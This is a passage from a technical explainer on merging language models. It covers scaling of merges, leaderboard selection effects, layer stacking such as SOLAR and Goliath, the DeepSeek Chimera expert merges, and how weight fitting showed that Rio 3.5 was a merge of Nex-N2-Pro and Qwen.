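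Only the last term depends on k. It measures the damage from the parents' individual deviations from the mean, and it shrinks as more parents are averaged. In this account, adding parents brings the merge closer to the base model plus the average task vector rather than accumulating skills, and the floor is the loss at that point.

The account also fits the benchmark scores of Hitit and colleagues surprisingly well, although Wang and colleagues don't claim that their law holds for such scores. A single parent scored 1.11 points below the base on average, and a merge of twelve scored 1.02 points above it. A curve of the form F − A/k through those two values predicts the changes in the middle row.

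| | 2 parents | 4 parents | 6 parents | 8 parents | 10 parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted change (points) | +0.05 | +0.63 | +0.83 | +0.92 | +0.98 |
| Measured change (points) | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.74 | +0.87 | +0.93 |

On this curve F is 1.2, so merging even an unlimited number of similar parents would raise the score only about 1.2 points above the base model's. More than half of the improvement from one parent to twelve just restores general ability that a typical fine-tuned version had lost.

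Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama and Gemma models and with a pool of sixteen fields that included Japanese, Korean and medicine. They could also predict the whole curve from merges of one, two and four parents, so a user would not need to build the larger merges. Scores on ordinary benchmarks rose until about three parents and then levelled off, and they were much noisier than the loss.

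The scaling law compares an average merge with an average parent, so it can't show whether any merge beats its best parent. Some of the gain it attributes to merging also comes from wider coverage, since on a test of nine fields, a group of six specialists is more likely than a group of two to include the right one for any given field. Variation between groups also falls partly because of the design, as groups of eight chosen from nine specialists are nearly identical.

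Wang and colleagues describe larger models as easier to merge. The average loss of nine-parent merges fell 42%, from 0.739 with 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 with 32 billion. But larger models have lower loss even before merging, and the merging term in their formula, A(N), was flat or fell only slightly with size. The PaLM-2 results are better evidence that size affects merging, because Yadav and colleagues compared each merge with specialists of the same size.

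Both teams found that the choice of method matters less in large models. With 32 billion weights and eight parents, the four methods that Wang and colleagues tried differed by about 2% in loss. Yadav and colleagues found little difference between their methods at 64 billion weights, and suggest that plain averaging is good enough at that size. These results are consistent with the wide gaps between methods that Hitit and colleagues measured, which came mostly from subspace methods that neither team tested, on models of at most 8 billion weights.

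### Abilities that no parent had

A merged model has a new ability if it can do a task that all its parents fail. Most tests of merging can't detect this because they check each parent's skill separately. For example, a merged model that answers medical questions and then maths questions has only shown abilities that its parents already had. The clearest example of a new ability is the model that Akiba and colleagues found by evolutionary search, which solves maths problems in Japanese by combining two skills that its parents had only separately.

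Task analogies, which Ilharco and colleagues used to classify Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp examples, come close to the same thing. They also tested the method on images, dividing 125 kinds of object into two halves and each half into photographs and sketches. To make a model that recognised sketches of the second half, they added the task vectors for sketches of the first half and photographs of the second half, then subtracted the one for photographs of the first half. This improved accuracy on the target group when they had little or no training data for it.

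The gains were small where the starting models were already good. On Yelp reviews, the analogy improved on a model trained only on labelled Amazon reviews by 1.3 points for the smallest T5 model, 0.7 for the middle one and 0.1 for the largest. On Amazon reviews, with the roles reversed, the gains were 1.1, 1.9 and 0.4 points. Before the arithmetic, all of these models already classified more than 85% of reviews from the other site correctly, so the analogy improved an existing ability.

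The broadest evidence comes from the PaLM-2 experiments. Yadav and colleagues tested their merges on four kinds of task that no specialist had trained on, including choosing the right ending for a story and identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Most merges did better than the base model. For the larger instruction-tuned models, merges of more than six specialists also beat a single model trained on all eight kinds of task together. This favours merging, since a jointly trained model is usually harder to beat than the base model.

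However, the study compared the merges with the base model and the jointly trained model, not with every parent. The largest relative gain, about 30%, came from merging specialists made from the plain 64-billion-weight model, and Yadav and colleagues attribute the size of that gain to how poorly the model did on its own. The base models could already do these general language tasks to some degree, so the merges improved existing abilities rather than adding new ones.

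### Merged models on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Until 2025, Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models by benchmark score. Song and Zheng write that merged models reached its top places, which they present as a sign that combining models produces capabilities beyond those of the individual fine-tuned versions. The ranking does show that merges could score well on its tests, but two other things can also lift a merge to the top of a public ranking without making it more capable.

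One is contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions or close copies of them. If a parent has memorised answers, its task vector contains them, and part of that memory may pass into the merge. The person merging the models sees only their weights, not their training data, so can't easily tell. Someone who picks parents for their high leaderboard scores is also more likely to pick contaminated ones.

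The other is selection, since the best score among many merges is partly luck. Suppose someone builds fifty merges that would each get 70% right in the long run, and tests each on 1,000 questions. Chance alone would typically move each score about 1.4 points up or down, and if the merges' errors were independent, the best of the fifty would score around 73%. On a test of 10,000 questions, the best would still gain about one point. Merges from the same parents make many of the same mistakes, so the true inflation is smaller, but a ranking combines the choices of many people who are all trying to do well on the same questions.

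Testing on new questions solves both problems, which a leaderboard with published tests can't do. About two-thirds of Fan and colleagues' gain for Qwen2.5-3B disappeared with a fixed mixing share, but Akiba and colleagues' Japanese maths model kept its large lead on questions that weren't used to choose it. Selection can therefore account for most of a small general gain, while a large gain on a specific combination of skills can remain on new questions.

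Hitit and colleagues merged random groups of models, which removes the effect of selecting parents, and several of their sixteen benchmarks come from the leaderboard. Their best method gained about one point. If a merge beat its base model by five or ten points on the same tests, most of that lead must have come from something else, such as better parents, a well-tuned recipe, luck or contamination. A leaderboard score doesn't show how much each contributed.

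## Can a larger model be built by stacking layers or combining experts?

Stacking layers or combining experts easily produces a larger model, but the extra size alone has rarely made the model better. A developer can copy layers from one or two models into a longer stack, or put the feed-forward blocks of several models side by side as experts, and the result will run. A 48-layer stack of Mistral-7B's layers scored below the original 32-layer model on a public leaderboard, and a stack with the same layout beat the original only after further pretraining. The gains reported without training came from repeating a few middle layers, which adds little size.

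### Why copied layers still work

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so repeating one doesn't erase anything. If Fₙ stands for everything that layer n adds, and hₙ is the stream after the layer has run once, running it a second time gives

h′ = hₙ + Fₙ(hₙ)

The second pass starts from a stream that already contains the first pass's addition. If that addition is small compared with the stream, the second input resembles the first, so the layer adds something similar again.

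A stacked model's weak point is the seam, where a layer receives its input from a layer it never followed in training. *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) measures this by layer distance, the gap between two neighbouring layers' positions in the original model, which is normally 1. Running layers 0 to 31 of a 32-layer model twice in a row puts layer 0 after layer 31, a distance of 31.

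Copying the first or last layers also does more harm than copying the middle ones. David Noel Ng, an independent developer who posts as dnhkng, looked for the reason in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*. He ran an English fact, an English poem and Chinese translations of both through Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. He then compared the streams after each layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two streams point the same way.

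Across the layers, a text and its translation scored 0.920 on average, two different texts in the same language scored 0.882, and different texts in different languages scored 0.835. After Ng subtracted what all four streams had in common, language mattered most in about the first five layers and again near the end, while meaning mattered most from about layer 10 to layer 50.

He infers that the early layers convert text into a shared internal format and the last layers convert it back. The middle layers read and write the same format, so an earlier middle layer can take a later one's output as input. Four short texts are weak evidence for this, but the layers he found useful to repeat were also in the middle.

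### Goliath 120B

The best-known early stack is Goliath 120B, which a developer called alpindale made with mergekit and released in November 2023. It combines Xwin and Euryale, two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights and 80 layers each. The recipe on Hugging Face's *Goliath 120B* page alternates nine blocks of layers from the two models, beginning and ending with Xwin. Each block after the first starts about seven layers before the previous one ended, so the total comes to 137 layers. The finished model has 118 billion weights and received no further training.

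Nobody seems to know how well it does on standard benchmarks. Its page still lists benchmarks as "coming soon". When users asked for a leaderboard entry in the discussion *Please submit to HF Leaderboard*, a Hugging Face employee replied that the model did not fit in the memory of the company's test machines. The maker of a similar 120-billion-weight stack ran into the same limit and described failing to run a standard test at home in a Hugging Face discussion about benchmarks.

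The enthusiasm came largely from one user's home-made comparison of a heavily compressed copy of Goliath with GPT-4. Even the person who cited that comparison when requesting a leaderboard entry warned that it was meant for a particular purpose, not as a general test.

### SOLAR 10.7B

Kim and colleagues, at the South Korean company Upstage AI, stacked layers from a single model and then trained the result. They made two copies of Mistral-7B's 32 layers, cut the last eight layers off the first copy and the first eight off the second, and joined the two. The resulting 48 layers run from 0 to 23 and then from 8 to 31, so layers 8 to 23 appear twice. Where the copies meet, the layer number drops by 15, from 23 to 8. Joining two uncut copies would have made it drop by 31.

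They report that performance fell below the original model's at first and recovered quickly during continued pretraining. Their paper gives no scores for the untrained stack, but a hobbyist had already published an untrained stack with the same layout. Undi95 (2023), in *Mistral-11B-v0.1*, joined layers 0 to 23 of Mistral-7B to layers 8 to 31 and made no other changes. That model's results on the Open LLM Leaderboard therefore show the effect of stacking alone. The table gives scores in per cent on the six tests the leaderboard used at the time.

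| Test | Mistral-7B | Untrained stack | SOLAR 10.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 59.98 | 59.56 | 61.95 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 83.31 | 81.17 | 84.60 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 64.16 | 63.56 | 65.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.15 | 40.67 | 45.04 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 78.37 | 76.64 | 83.66 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 37.83 | 26.69 | 55.50 |
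| Average | 60.97 | 58.05 | 66.04 |

The untrained stack scored lower on every test. Most of the losses were small, but it lost 11 points in maths, where an answer takes many steps and one mistake makes it wrong. Undi95 called this the first such method he found "acceptable". He suspected that duplicating the first eight layers confuses the model, which fits Ng's account of what those layers do.

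SOLAR beat Mistral-7B by 5.1 points on average, and more than half of that gain came from maths. We can't tell from this comparison how much the extra layers contributed, because SOLAR was also trained on more text than the released Mistral-7B. A fair test would also train the smaller model further, as *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) does in its experiments on Llama models.

After instruction tuning and training on preferences between answers, SOLAR averaged 74.2, above Qwen 72B's 73.6. But Qwen was an untuned base model, and it led by 11 points on MMLU (77.4 against 66.2). SOLAR's MMLU score had risen only 2 points from Mistral-7B's. The long sequence of training steps improved its test scores without giving it the knowledge of a 72-billion-weight model.

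Other developers have followed the same two steps. *XMainframe* (2024), which describes a model for old business software, expanded DeepSeek-Coder from 30 layers to 48 and then trained the result for the same reason. LLaMA Pro, one of the methods compared in *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, avoids the initial drop. It inserts copied layers whose output starts at zero, so the larger model at first gives the same answers as the smaller one and changes only as training adjusts the new layers. SOLAR and its successors are all grade (c), arithmetic followed by repair training.

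### Repeating a few middle layers

SOLAR's layout amounts to running layers 8 to 23 twice. Ng did the same with much smaller blocks and tested them to find the best one. In mid-2024 he repeated seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B, without gradient training or changing any weights. Ng's *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026) reports that the resulting model, RYS-XLarge (for "repeat your self"), took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

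He chose the block by running hard maths questions and EQ-Bench, a test of judging people's emotions, on two consumer graphics cards. The leaderboard used six other tests, so he avoided the common problem of selecting a merge on the same scores used to rank it. In a 2026 summary he reported that the model improved on all six, and that the top four models on the leaderboard still descended from it. The leaderboard closed in 2025, so it doesn't include newer models.

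Ng returned to the idea in 2026 with Qwen3.5-27B. He repeated every block of consecutive layers in turn and scored each version on 16 maths questions and 16 EQ-Bench scenarios. He then tried combinations of blocks (3,024 candidates), repeated single layers up to eight times, and trained a small prediction program on these results to rank two million further arrangements. Finally, he tested 397 leading candidates on 120 new maths questions and 139 scenarios. For all but four, a smaller model did at least as well.

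| Layers run twice | Extra layers | Gain in maths | Gain on EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 (1.6%) | +0.018 | +0.095 |
| 31–33 | 3 (4.7%) | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 30–34 | 5 (7.8%) | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 26–33 | 8 (12.5%) | +0.028 | +0.101 |

For comparison, the unmodified model had scored 0.876 in maths and 0.739 on EQ-Bench in one of the earlier searches. Nearly all the improvement came with the first extra layer, mostly on EQ-Bench. The maths questions covered square roots, cube roots and products, a narrow sample of what people use language models for.

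The search on 32 questions also overstated the gains of its top scorers. The best single block, layers 24 to 34, gained 0.210 on the two tests combined. No model in the final comparison gained more than 0.129, and that block would have made the list if it had gained more. More than a third of its apparent gain therefore disappeared on new questions. The remaining gains are somewhat biased in the same way, because Ng picked the four models from 397 using the scores he then reported.

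Ng has also changed his explanation. He concluded from the 72-billion-weight model that repeating a single layer does nothing, because layers work in circuits of about seven that must be kept whole. In Qwen3.5-27B, however, repeating one layer gave most of the gain. He now places the essential circuit around layers 30 to 34, but if a circuit can be seven layers long in one model and one layer long in another, his theory predicts little about a new model until someone has run the search.

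An outside hobbyist found something similar in a small model. The blog post *One Layer, +12%*, on the site Austin's Nerdy Things, reports a 12% gain from repeating a single layer, found in a search of 667 configurations. With that many candidates, some of the gain is probably luck.

All of this is grade (b), and Ng spent 14 hours of computing on the combinations of blocks alone.

### Kyle Hessling's 18-billion-weight stack

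In April 2026, news sites reported that an independent developer, Kyle Hessling, had built a "Frankenstein" model that beat one of Alibaba's. He had taken two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, both fine-tuned by a developer called Jackrong, and run all 32 layers of one followed by all 32 layers of the other. Jackrong had trained the first, Qwopus, on reasoning in the style of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and the second on reasoning from the Chinese model GLM-5.1. The combined model took its embeddings and final table from Qwopus. Mergekit couldn't handle the architecture, so Hessling wrote his own script.

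Where the two models join, layer 31 of the Qwopus model is followed by layer 0 of the GLM model, the largest possible jump in layer number. The combined model still worked most of the time, but by Hessling's own account it occasionally produced garbled code, with malformed blocks and unmatched brackets.

He repaired this with gradient training. *Qwopus GLM 18B Merged GGUF*, a copy of the model's page on Hugging Face, describes an adapter attached to the attention and feed-forward blocks and trained for 1,000 steps on Jackrong's data, which took about 14 hours on one high-end consumer graphics card. He released the repaired model, so it belongs to grade (c). The page still includes the line "No additional training was performed" from before the repair, so anyone sorting published models by their descriptions could easily misclassify it.

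Hessling scored the models on 44 tests of his own, covering tasks such as reasoning, using tools and writing code.

| Model | Tests passed (of 44) | Programming tests (of 15) | Tokens per second | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwopus 9B, the first parent | 41 | 13 | 126 | 5.3 GB |
| 18B stack before repair | 39 | 11 | – | – |
| 18B stack after repair | 40 | 12 | 66 | 9.2 GB |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 38 | 12 | 174 | 22 GB |

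The stack passed 40 of 44 tests and the 35-billion-weight model passed 38, though Shah (2026), in *Frankenstein AI outperforms rival models*, wrote that the stack outperformed the other model "across 40 capability tests". The two passed the same number of programming tests. With about 40 passes, chance alone can move a score by two tests either way, so the table can't reliably rank the four models.

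The parent is the more useful comparison. It passed one more test than the repaired stack, ran nearly twice as fast and took up just over half the space. On this evidence, doubling the layers had no benefit. The 35-billion-weight model is also an odd choice for comparing size, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion weights per token. This is why it ran fastest despite its large file.

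Training error fell from 1.02 to 0.62. Hessling takes this as confirmation that the seam caused mistakes, but error normally falls when a model trains on new data, whether or not it has a seam. Stronger evidence comes from his test of the repaired model on six web-programming tasks, where it passed 62 of 63 checks and produced no garbled text. He did not report results on the same tasks for the unrepaired stack or the parent models.

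One of those tasks was the game Snake, where the model passed 11 of 12 checks. But when Shah tried to get a basic Snake game from the model on an Apple MacBook, it reasoned for forty minutes, reached its output limit and never delivered working code. Shah blames the stacked reasoning layers for sending the model into loops. They may be the cause, but both parents had trained on long worked reasoning and may already have had the problem. Nobody can tell which without giving each parent the same request.

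### What the extra layers cost

Running time and, in most cases, memory grow in proportion to the number of layers. Goliath does about 1.7 times as much work per token as either parent. Even a compressed copy takes up 97 GB, according to Ollama's *goliath:120b-q6_K* page, which is more than four 24 GB consumer graphics cards can hold. OpenRouter, a site that sells access to many models, lists *Goliath 120B* (2023) at $3.75 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, but no provider has served the model there since 30 May 2026.

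When the repeated layers come from the same model, a program can keep one copy of their weights and run it twice, so it needs extra memory only for the data that each attention block stores about earlier tokens. Ng plans to release versions that work this way, which would let his enlarged models run on the same card as the original. This doesn't help with stacks of two different fine-tuned models, like Goliath or Hessling's.

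Scores also improve less as more layers are added. In Ng's search on the small question sets, repeating two blocks made the model 12.5% larger and raised the combined score on the two tests by 0.221. The best arrangement of four blocks made it 48% larger and raised the score by 0.240. Developers still build larger stacks, such as StargazerLabs' *Qwen3.8-32B-Jumbo*, which inserts layers from Qwen3.6-27B into Qwen3.8-27B to reach 76 layers and 31.9 billion weights.

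### Turning ordinary models into experts

Mergekit can also enlarge a model by adding experts to each layer. Its mixture-of-experts tool takes several fine-tuned models with the same architecture and keeps the attention blocks of one of them. In each layer, it uses the feed-forward blocks of all the models as experts.

A mixture-of-experts model also needs a router, a small table in each layer used to choose which experts handle each token. Pretraining normally sets the router's values together with the experts' weights, but Mergekit builds the router from example prompts. The user writes a few prompts for each expert, such as medical questions for the medical model, and Mergekit runs them through the base model and records the hidden states at every layer. The average for an expert's prompts becomes that expert's row in the router. The user can also add prompts that the expert should not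 get, and Mergekit subtracts their average from the row.

The finished model multiplies a token's stream by each row to score the experts, then combines the outputs of the highest-scoring ones, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Suppose the medical row is (1, 0), the coding row is (0, 1), and a token's stream is (2, 1). The scores are 2 and 1, and the standard conversion into shares gives the medical expert e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%, and the coding expert 27%.

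This takes a few forward passes and no gradients, but the router is crude because it only matches inputs to the topics of a handful of prompts, whereas a trained router learns which expert produces the better continuation. The example rows above are at right angles, but real ones are not. Ng found that the streams at any one layer are very similar whatever the text, because they share a large common part. Rows made from plain averages will include that part, so the router may hardly distinguish between experts unless the subtracted prompts remove it. The experts also receive their input from another model's attention blocks, which they were not fine-tuned with.

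If a router picks the best two experts and there are only two, every token runs through both feed-forward blocks, and the router only sets the proportions. The feed-forward blocks hold 78% of Mistral-7B's 7.2 billion weights, so combining two such models gives 12.9 billion weights and combining four gives 24.2 billion. If the router picks two experts, either combination does about 1.8 times as much work per token as a single model.

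Public scores for these models are hard to interpret. Hugging Face hosts Mixtral_11Bx2_MoE_19B, whose name indicates that it combines two 11-billion-weight models. Its leaderboard average is 74.41, while the single tuned SOLAR, with about 11 billion weights, scored 74.20 on the same six tests. If the two parents were of similar quality, using nearly twice the weights raised the score by only 0.21 points.

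### Assembly of Experts

*Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025), from the German company TNG Technology Consulting, avoided the router problem by merging two models that already were mixtures of experts with trained routers. The Chinese company DeepSeek had fine-tuned both from the same base, so expert 17 in a given layer of one corresponds to expert 17 in the same layer of the other. R1, from January 2025, writes out long reasoning before it answers, while V3-0324, from March 2025, answers directly and briefly.

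The result is no larger than its parents. All three models have 671 billion weights and use about 37 billion of them to process each token. The first three of the 61 layers have ordinary feed-forward blocks. Each of the other 58 has shared experts that process every token and 256 routed experts, from which the router chooses eight for each token.

The files divide the weights into 91,991 tables, and the method treats each separately. With V3-0324 as the base, the merged version of table l is

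W*ₗ = λ₁Wₗ(V3-0324) + λ₂Wₗ(R1), if l is in the chosen set and the two versions differ by more than δ

W*ₗ = Wₗ(V3-0324), otherwise

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the mixing shares, which add up to 1. The difference is an average over all the numbers in the table. Klagges and colleagues varied the mixing share, the threshold δ, and the set of tables, which was either all of them or only the routed experts.

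Each model's score was its average on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, and MT-Bench, a test of chat answers. Every merge worked, which fits the idea that models fine-tuned from one base stay in one low-loss region. In contrast, Fan and colleagues saw a collapse when they mixed Qwen models of different sizes in similar proportions. As the threshold rose, the shared experts returned to their V3-0324 versions first, followed by the attention tables. Answers got shorter, but scores fell only once the merge began to lose R1's routed experts.

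This led to DeepSeek R1T Chimera, which TNG Technology Consulting released on 27 April 2025. It combines all of R1's routed experts with the rest of V3-0324, including the attention blocks, shared experts and routers. The final recipe copies each table whole from one parent or the other, without averaging. Klagges and colleagues report about the same combined score as R1 with about 40% fewer output tokens. Each token takes the same amount of compute, so generating an answer takes about 40% less.

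The combined score rose gradually as R1's share of the mix increased, but the reasoning behavior appeared suddenly. To measure it, Klagges and colleagues forced every answer to begin with the marker that opens R1's reasoning, and counted how often the model later wrote the marker that closes it. Merges usually wrote the closing marker when R1's share was 0.504 or more and generally didn't when it was lower, so a plain average, with a share of 0.5, falls just below the threshold. Answer length also jumped near an equal mix, though by less when only the experts were merged.

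A smooth change in weights can have such an abrupt effect because a model writes one token at a time. As R1's share rises, the probability of the closing marker presumably rises smoothly, but the text changes only when the marker becomes the most likely next token. Someone who tested merges only at 0.4 and 0.6 would see two different kinds of model but could not tell from the scores where between them the behavior changed.

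A successor, R1T2, adds DeepSeek's updated R1-0528 as a third parent and divides the tables among the three more finely. In *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025), TNG describes it as about 20% faster than R1 and more than twice as fast as R1-0528. TNG also reports that it scores clearly above R1 and somewhat below R1-0528 on science questions and competition maths. All these models share an architecture, so the speed comes from shorter answers. TNG lists consistent use of the reasoning markers as another major improvement, which implies that the first Chimera did not always use them properly.

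These are TNG's own measurements. The company chose the recipe for R1T after benchmarking many merges, so R1T is closer to grade (b) than to pure arithmetic. In late May 2025 one hosting service was processing close to 5 billion tokens a day with the model. Copying the tables takes only disk space, but TNG ran its tests on servers with eight data-centre cards each.

Training can also shorten answers, and may do it better than merging. Klagges and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on its Kimi k1.5 model, where fine-tuning with a penalty for long answers gave more token-efficient models than merging a long-reasoning model with a short-reasoning one. They also cite a 2025 study in which it was hard to shorten answers substantially by merging models of 14 and 32 billion weights without losing reasoning quality.

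## Whose fine-tuning does a merge reuse?

A merge reuses the fine-tuning of whoever trained its parents, usually without paying for it. TNG could make its Chimera by copying tables because DeepSeek had already trained and published both parents. In June 2026 a company owned by the city of Rio de Janeiro released a model with 397 billion weights and said it had made the model by further training Alibaba's Qwen. The model turned out to be a blend of two Chinese models, and the company had credited only one.

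### Who pays for what

The base model's developer pays for pre-training. Each fine-tuner then pays for data, computing time and failed attempts. The person who merges the models pays only for downloads, disk space and any test runs.

The person merging the models also adds very little information. The parent models and a handful of coefficients determine a task-arithmetic merge, so anyone with the same files and recipe can produce the same weights. Nine coefficients fit in a few dozen bytes, and everything else in an 800-gigabyte file comes from training that other people did. Someone who makes a good merge of public models therefore keeps little advantage once the recipe is known.

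A merge can still be more useful than any of its parents, as Akiba and colleagues' Japanese maths model was, but it can only combine skills that someone has already trained into a published model.

A published model can go into any number of merges, so the scarce input is therefore good parents, meaning fine-tuned models that have learned something useful that the base model lacks. Most of the public fine-tuned versions that Hitit and colleagues merged scored below their own base model, and merging a dozen gained only about a point. General tests miss specialities, so the weaker versions may still have been useful to their makers, but the results do show that a large supply of public fine-tuned models isn't a large supply of general capability. One model with a big improvement, like the one used in Rio's merge, is worth more to someone merging models than a dozen ordinary ones.

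### The Rio 3.5 announcement

IplanRio, Rio de Janeiro's municipal information technology company, presented a family of six models built from Qwen in April 2026 and released a larger one, Rio 3.5 Open 397B, in June. The release consisted of 97 weight files totalling about 807 GB, according to an early press report, Exame's *Prefeitura do Rio lança IA própria e supera modelos abertos* (2026).

IplanRio later replaced the model card, the page that describes a model on Hugging Face, but the original text survives in a copy of the model, Manusagents' *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*. In that text, IplanRio described the model as its own development, "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B", and released it under the MIT licence, which has very few conditions. It reported large gains over Qwen on software tests, such as 70.8 against 52.5 on one and 23.0 against 6.0 on another. The acknowledgements thanked the Qwen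 team and the inventors of SwiReasoning, a method that changes how a model reasons while it runs, but didn't mention any other model.

Nex-AGI, a laboratory at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, had already released Nex-N2-Pro, which it made by training the same Qwen3.5 base further on long tasks that involve programming and tool use. On 14 June a user called 00INDEX opened an issue on Nex-AGI's GitHub page titled *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen*. The user accused IplanRio of publishing a direct merge of Nex-N2-Pro and the Qwen base, and said there was no evidence that IplanRio had done any training of its own.

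The first piece of evidence was how the model identified itself. IplanRio's online service put a hidden instruction, called a system prompt, before every conversation to tell the model that it was Rio. Nex-AGI removed the instruction and asked the model 120 questions about its identity. The model called itself Nex in 95 answers (79%), named Nex-AGI in 88 (73%) and never called itself Rio, according to *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), an account by the programming blog AkitaOnRails. AkitaOnRails points out that these answers alone don't prove a merge, because a model can pick up another model's name from its training data. A company that trained Qwen on text written by Nex-N2-Pro might get the same answers without merging anything.

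### Recovering the mixing share

The second piece of evidence came from the weights. If the merge was a weighted average with share α for Nex, then in every table of weights

Rio = α·Nex + (1 − α)·Qwen

Subtracting Qwen from both sides gives

Rio − Qwen = α·(Nex − Qwen)

The right-hand side is Nex-N2-Pro's task vector multiplied by α. Because Nex-AGI fine-tuned Nex-N2-Pro from Qwen, this merge is task arithmetic with a single task vector, and the result is the Qwen base plus a little over half of Nex-AGI's fine-tuning.

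Anyone who has all three models can compute both differences and look for the α that fits best. Let rⱼ be the difference between Rio and Qwen at position j of a table, and nⱼ the difference between Nex and Qwen. The usual method, least squares, gives

α = Σ rⱼnⱼ / Σ nⱼ²

This always gives some number, even for models that have nothing to do with each other, so a second number has to show how good the fit is. The cosine of the angle between the two lists of differences does this:

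cosine = Σ rⱼnⱼ / √(Σ rⱼ² · Σ nⱼ²)

It is 1 if one list is an exact positive multiple of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

In the four-weight example used for the merging methods, the base is (1.0, −0.5, 0.2, 0.8) and A's task vector is (0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.3). A merge with 60% of A has the weights (1.24, −0.56, 0.2, 0.98), which differ from the base by (0.24, −0.06, 0, 0.18). The fit gives a share of 0.156/0.26 = 0.6 and a cosine of 1. Fitting parent B to A in the same way gives a share of −0.19 and a cosine of −0.16, which correctly indicates that B isn't a diluted copy of A.

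The table shows the values Nex-AGI reported for Rio, as AkitaOnRails lists them. The last column is calculated from the cosine and gives the length of the part of Rio's change that is not in the direction of Nex's, as a percentage of the length of the whole change.

| Part of the network | Fitted share of Nex | Cosine | Left over (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 0.571 | 0.993 | 12 |
| Final output table | 0.574 | 0.991 | 13 |
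| Attention | 0.585 | 0.986 | 17 |
| Linear-attention tables | 0.586 | 0.984 | 18 |

The routed experts hold about 387 billion of the 397 billion weights, and The Context's *Rio's sovereign LLM falls apart* (2026) reports that the pattern held across all 60 layers. The article also explains that two random directions in a table with a hundred million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, so chance can't produce a cosine of 0.99, which is thousands of standard deviations away.

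That comparison is too easy, because the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base on similar tasks don't change in random directions. A more useful check is whether other fine-tuned versions of Qwen can also be explained as a blend in this way. Nex-AGI says in the issue that none of them can.

The fit isn't as exact as Nex-AGI claimed on X ("the recipe is exact"). The fitted shares are below 0.6, and they differ between parts of the network by several times the spread Nex-AGI gives for the experts (0.0016). Rounding could explain this, because the files store about two bytes per weight and fine-tuning often changes weights by only a few times the smallest step this format can record. If the weights in the example could have only one decimal place, the merge would be (1.2, −0.6, 0.2, 1.0), and fitting it would give a share of 0.58 and a cosine of 0.98, although the true share was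 0.6. The example matches Rio's figures partly by luck, but it shows that small discrepancies are compatible with a plain merge.

The fit doesn't exclude a little extra training, which could also leave such discrepancies. But training usually moves a model in its own direction, and only about an eighth of the length of the change in Rio's experts is in a different direction from Nex's. If IplanRio trained the published weights at all, that training changed them far less than Nex-AGI's had.

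The figures come from a party to the dispute, and neither AkitaOnRails nor tarruda, who made the compressed copy *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, repeated the calculation. But IplanRio soon admitted the merge, so only the training is still in question.

### IplanRio's explanation

IplanRio changed the model card about an hour after the accusation, according to AkitaOnRails, and removed the weight files. The new card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, describes the model as a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen followed by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to choose words more as a stronger model would in the same place. IplanRio says it uploaded the merged model by mistake instead of the finished one, apologises, and promises to upload the right files as soon as possible.

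*Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026) quotes a similar account that the company gave to the Brazilian technology site TecMundo. The company blamed the missing credit on human error and defended merging with the reuse argument, saying it chose the method for its efficiency and "fiscal responsibility" because it gives strong results for little computation.

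Uploading the wrong file is an ordinary mistake, and a merge followed by distillation would be a reasonable way to build a model. Such a model would belong to grade (c), but nobody outside the company can judge it without its weights.

But a wrong upload doesn't explain why the original card named only Qwen. By IplanRio's own account, the finished model was also built from Nex-N2-Pro, so the card would have been incomplete for either file.

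Public statements about the funding also conflicted. Eduardo Cavaliere, the mayor, said the model had been trained in Rio with public funding over the previous year. Rafael Coelho, the project's chief scientist, replied that the team had spent no public money and had traded old training code for computing credits. Press reports gave a cost of 500,000 reais, but Exame attributes this to the earlier generation of models and gives no figure for Rio 3.5.

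### What the Qwen share did

Nex-AGI's scores help show what IplanRio gained by mixing Qwen back in. The table takes the Qwen and Rio scores from the original card and the Nex-N2-Pro scores from Nex-AGI's *Nex N2 mini* page. The two sources give the same figures for other models on these tests, such as 24 for Kimi-K2.6 on DeepSWE, so the scores are probably comparable.

| Test | Qwen3.5 base | Rio 3.5 | Nex-N2-Pro |
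|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software work) | 6.0 | 23.0 | 33.6 |
| Apex (reasoning) | 9.4 | 29.2 | 36.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing code) | 76.2 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 88.4 | 90.9 | 90.7 |

Rio scored between its parents on four of the five tests and 0.2 points above Nex on the fifth. On DeepSWE, the merge kept 62% of the improvement from Nex-AGI's training. Plain averaging usually dilutes fine-tuning this way, and someone who wanted the best model for software engineering would have done better to use Nex-N2-Pro unchanged.

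Part of Rio's lead over Qwen also came from how IplanRio ran the model. Exame reports a project member's figures for IMOAnswerBench, a set of competition maths problems. The base model scored 80.9, and the model with what he called additional training scored 84.5. SwiReasoning, which doesn't change the weights, raised this to 89.5, so it accounted for more than half of the total gain. If the other scores also used SwiReasoning, the weights alone were further behind Nex than the table suggests. It isn't clear whether IplanRio tested the merge or the distilled model it says it meant to publish.

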